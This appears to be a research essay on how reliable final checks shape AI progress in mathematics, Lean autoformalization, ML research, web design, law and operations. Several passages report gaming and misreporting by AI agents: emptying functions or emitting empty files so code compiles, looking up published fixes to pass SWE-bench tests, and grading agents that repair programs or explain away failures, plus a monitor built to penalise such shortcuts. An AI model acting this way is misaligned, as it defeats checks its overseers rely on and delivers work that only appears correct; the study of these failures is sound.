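The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a rough comparison between systems that use Lean and systems that reason in ordinary language. Each year, contestants write full proofs for six problems, and human graders mark them out of a total of 42. In 2024, Google used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems in two to three days, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026).

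A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, two Chinese companies got full marks for the first time: RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*) and Huawei (Jurnalul, 2026, *Premieră mondială*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so.

So ordinary-language systems went from 35 points to a perfect score within a year, even though nothing like a compiler checks the sentences of an English or Chinese proof. Lin, Tang and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a formal prover that works in Lean, also reached medal level, using extensive search and a great deal of computation. Because the systems differ in size, training and computing budget, comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of Lean's feedback. RedNote's parent company told the press that the rules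 banned human help, but this doesn't rule out help from software.

Together with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, this progress is strong evidence that a model can become very good at mathematics without automatic checks on its steps, though such checks may still help. To measure their value, researchers would need to train two copies of a strong model on the same theorems, one with Lean's feedback on individual steps and one with only its pass-or-fail result for the whole proof, at a much larger scale than Kim and Yun's experiment.

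A model may also supply some of the missing feedback itself. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work. In one example, it squared an equation with nested square roots, then stopped and started again from the original equation. Training did not reward this behaviour directly, but it presumably spread because attempts that included it more often ended in the right answer. Comparing several attempts provides another check. Taking the most common answer from a group of attempts raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%.

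Like an agent that writes its own tests, a model that checks its own answer can repeat its misreading of the problem. Training on final answers can't fully correct this, because it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In the counting problem, someone who finds 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5 has made two mistakes but still gets the correct total of 47. Lightman and colleagues found that a grader trained on the overall verdicts of their large step grader did better than one trained on the answer key, which accepts such solutions.

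## Fields with many small checks but no reliable final one

Lean can check a proof, but not whether someone has translated the theorem into Lean correctly. Similarly, software can catch many small mistakes in much professional work, but nothing can judge the finished result both reliably and with little effort. As with the website that has to be easy to use, AI should be getting better at this work if early error reports matter most, and mainly producing well-formed work of uncertain quality if the final check matters most.

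### Translating theorems into Lean

Before anyone tries to prove a statement, Lean can check that its syntax is valid, that every name in it exists and that its types fit together. A statement that passes has a definite meaning, but it still may not mean what was intended.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f reaches a maximum on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. A faithful translation requires the set to contain at least one point, and states that for some x in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. A second version omits the requirement that the set contain a point, so it is false for an empty set. A third swaps the order, stating that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). Choosing x = y proves this whether or not f reaches a maximum.

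Lean's conventions can also make a formula that looks exactly like the original mean something else. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out that in the natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 and 7 / 2 equals 3. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an even simpler failure, in which the first five files from an automatic translator compiled because they were empty. The developers then required each file to declare something, but the translator produced new kinds of files that compiled without stating the theorem.

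Judging a translation requires understanding both versions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used two language models to approximate this judgment. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs from a separate system.

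They then tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 (87.2%) translations that compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) passed the full test. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The two models had been too strict about the remaining 13.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without each of its tools. Lean's error messages produced most of the increase in compiling translations, but nearly half of that increase came from translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent can remove an error by changing what the statement claims, much as the agents working on Bun removed compiler errors by emptying functions. The messages couldn't show which translations were right, but they still raised the share that passed by 22 to 31 percentage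 points, depending on how strict the judges were.

Smaller models and harder mathematics make the gap wider. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested freely downloadable models on statements from graduate textbooks, using a trained model to judge whether the translations had the right meaning. Kimina 7B had the highest compile rate, 27.3%, but only 2.3% of its translations both compiled and had the right meaning, one of the worst results of any model. ReForm 8B compiled less often, at 19.0%, but got 9.8% right. The figures for meaning are rough, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 75% of the statements in a separate test.

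Like software tests, an automated final judgement can reject correct work or accept wrong work. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes one method that compares a translation with a reference version and rejects correct translations that are worded differently. Another checks whether later theorems that depend on the translated one still compile, but they can compile even when the translation is wrong.

Some evidence suggests translations that compile are more consistent than these results imply. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) gave leading models reworded versions of the same statement. When both translations compiled, they were usually equivalent. But two equivalent translations can contain the same mistake, and most of the translations didn't compile.

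### Data analysis and machine-learning research

Suppose the shop wants to know whether free delivery raised its sales. An agent compares December, when delivery was free, with November and reports a rise of 40%. Software can check that the data loaded, that no prices are missing and that the monthly totals match the accounts. The conclusion may still be wrong, because people buy presents in December. Software could check that conclusion only if someone already knew the true effect of free delivery.

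Machine-learning research has the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested finished work directly, using research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of new data differs from the data a model has learned to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use per question, rented processors and web access, but they could not look up the findings because neither paper was public. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

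The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had based their conclusions on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificially generated. In the study of changing data, the agent tried several signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no signal of this type could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the study of personas, the agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit, and both agents stopped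 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could get criticism by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, so seeing a fairly accurate final verdict didn't rescue the work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might work as a training reward, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

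Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had found nothing useful. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. The experiment can't show whether the missing final check caused the failures, because long, open-ended projects might be difficult for agents even with a perfect judge.

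### Web interface design

Script-error reports and automated button tests show that a page loads and its parts respond, but a "Pay" button that passes every test may still be hard to find because it sits below three advertisements.

Alibaba's Qwen team notes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that code without errors can still produce ugly web pages, broken animations and wrong responses to clicks. The team had a language model grade web pages from their code and screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per task, and compared the grades with people's. Over 671 tasks, the automatic judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which model did the judging.

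The judge seems to be less dependable on individual pages. The paper also reports a "battle agreement" of 34% to 41% over about 15,700 cases. If these are head-to-head comparisons between two pages, as seems likely, the judge's choice of the better page often differed from people's, although ties may account for part of this. Errors on single pages can average out in a ranking of models, but a training reward applies to single attempts. These figures compare an automatic judge with human taste, so they don't show how many error-free pages people would dislike.

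### Legal drafting

Software can check that a contract defines every term it capitalises and that every cross-reference leads to an existing clause. It can also check that a court case cited in a brief exists and contains the words quoted from it. These checks would catch an invented case, which is a serious error, but they do not assess the quality of the argument.

Suppose clause 4 of the shop's contract with a supplier provides for full compensation for late delivery, but clause 12 limits all compensation to the price of the goods. Every term and reference is correct, but the shop can't tell how much it would receive if a late delivery ruined its Christmas sales. A lawyer would want to settle this before anyone signs.

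Courts deliver final verdicts, but slowly, at great expense, and only on documents that end up in a dispute. The verdict also depends on the facts and on the other side's lawyers, so a weak brief can win. In a fair test, experienced lawyers would read briefs that had all passed the citation checks, without knowing who or what wrote them, and decide which were good enough to file. Without such results, we can use legal drafting to illustrate the problem, but not to judge how well AI copes with it.

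### Running production systems

Production engineers keep online services working. Before making a change, they can validate the configuration files, rehearse the change on a copy of the system and set up automatic alarms. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) says that AI still struggles with tasks such as changing the layout of a database spread over several machines and in constant use. Each command can be valid and the rehearsal can succeed, but the real change might block customers' orders for ten minutes because the copy never had as many customers as the live system.

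Beckett does not think more training data would solve this, because the work lacks coding's feedback loop. A companion essay, *AI for Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026), argues that correctness lies in the live system and how it is controlled, not in the files an engineer produces. Beckett's follow-up, *a world model for operations* (2026), adds that the signal usually comes from incidents, which makes it a poor basis for an automatic reward. Beckett argues from experience and does not give a measured failure rate.

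Outages can be too rare to show quickly which of two configurations is more reliable. Suppose that one configuration causes an outage every six months on average and another every two years, and that outages happen at random. The first has an 85% chance of getting through a month without an outage, and the second has a 96% chance, so a quiet month is weak evidence of which one is in use. Over a year, the chances are 14% and 61%, which is more informative but still leaves a lot to luck, and training needs thousands of such results.

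A simulator could run a year of traffic in an afternoon, which would give developers a partial final check. It would cover only the kinds of failure its builders thought to include, and some of the worst outages come from combinations nobody expected.

### Whether AI is advancing in these fields

Translation into Lean has improved quickly. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the only judge, it accepted 21% of its own translations and 83% of those by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that had compiled, but a second review classed only four of these as real errors. Two AI models carried out that review, and one of them was Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore partly assessing its own work. The same review procedure had matched human reviewers well on earlier cases.

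So the best models may have nearly closed the gap between compiling and being right on textbook statements. This counts against a strict version of the final-check explanation, in which AI can't become good at anything without a reliable verdict. But translation has an approximate verdict that developers can train on, since two models can agree with people about nine times in ten. *MathForm* (2026) includes a model's judgement of meaning in its training reward. It uses the same instructions to select training data and to evaluate the result, so its scores could miss any mistake that the judge makes consistently. The newer models may also translate better because they are better at mathematics in general.

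The Qwen team built a better, interactive judge of web pages and used it to train a model. The judge plans a checklist of actions, such as clicking a menu or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a language model compares the recording with the checklist. A partly trained Qwen model made four versions of each page, and the team trained it on the ones the judge preferred. The model's score on a test graded by people rose from 78 to 84. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the judge's choices, because the comparison is with the same model before this training.

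In machine-learning research, agents have done well on tasks with a fixed measure and badly on an open question. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier projects in which a program scored the result. In one, agents searched for ways to train a small language model faster, and the project's developers reported that the agents beat the human baseline. Agents have parsers, error messages and test runs in both kinds of research, so these tools can't explain the difference. The final score could explain it, although the scored tasks are also narrower and need less originality.

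Kirgis and colleagues had first run the agents without extended reasoning, and those agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. The rejected papers, written with extended reasoning, were better, but the failures in judgement remained. This evidence suggests that AI has advanced most in the fields where developers have found a usable substitute for the final judgement.

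### Rubrics in place of a final check

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. A language model checks the finished answer against each criterion. This produces a final score for work that has no answer key, and the unmet criteria show where the answer falls short.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. One version of their reward is

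reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In their example, a patient's blood has become dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The table shows how the reward would score an answer that recommends all 780 at once.

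| Criterion, in short | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units at first | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the measure of acidity | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

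The answer earns 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38, despite giving advice that the reference answer warns against. If the other answers in its GRPO group scored lower, training would make this one more likely. In a second version of the method, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, perhaps because a judge can give a low score for a dangerous dose alone.

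Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The next table gives the results of one experiment, in which they held back 1,000 conversations for testing. In every row, a language model supplied the reward.

| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
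| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points on their own, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Rubrics can therefore help when nobody knows the right answer, but they work better when they are based on one. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric as a clear improvement on the reference answer, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.3 points.

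HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem because it has an answer key. Training with rubrics did up to 7% better on it, in relative terms, than training with a judge that had no rubric, which is a smaller gain than in the main tests.

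Rubrics can also supplement an existing final check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the answer is right, such as the two counting mistakes that cancel out to give 47. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), coding agents learned from either rubric scores or final tests. Training with the tests meant throwing out far more groups of attempts because every attempt in the group had the same score. Agents trained with the rubrics also came to finish in fewer steps, while those trained with the tests took more.

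### Why a fixed reward may stop working

Wei's law starts from tasks that are easier to check than to do. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this is reversing for coding agents, as models can now generate complicated programs more easily than anyone can verify them. Its central claim is that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to improve the check along with the model.

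The Qwen team wants a check to be practical to run at training scale, to reflect what the user wants, and to hold up when a model learns to exploit it. Most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Language models used as judges also scale and can cover more of it, but a stronger model learns their weaknesses. Human experts can judge whether work meets the user's needs and are hard to fool, but they can't grade millions of attempts.

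Both automatic kinds failed in the team's own training. Models rewarded by the judge of code and screenshots wrote longer and longer styling code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable. When repairing software projects, models learned to look up the published fix or exploit other shortcuts. The team wrote a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises such behaviour. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

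| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The first model looks better on the tests alone but worse by the monitor's measure, which shows how a reward can keep rising while the work gets worse. But the same monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so the second model may partly have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The team tried to limit this by having an agent search new attempts for unfamiliar tricks and adding them to the monitor's list during training.

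These experiments support the claim when the reward only approximates the goal. An answer key in mathematics, like the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is closer to the goal. That kind of reward stops working mainly when the model can solve all the problems, and the developer can then find harder ones. Rubrics for research papers or web pages are much more like the approximations that failed.

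Users can also judge the work, since they know what they asked for. The Qwen team had a model label about 536,000 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the users' replies expressed disapproval and only 3.5% approval. Most satisfied users just move on to the next request. A model trained with these labels solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the conversations. Users could give such feedback on legal drafting and design too, although a client may not notice a weak clause for years.

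To judge programs built from scratch, the team used an agent that had to write its own checklist from the specification and test the program against it. At first the agent often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or explained away failures. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but a still more detailed set of rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

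The team could detect that drop because the original projects had test suites that showed which program was best. A developer who rewrites a rubric for research papers has no test suite to check it against, and would need experts like the two reviewers of the rejected papers to grade a new batch of papers after each rewrite.
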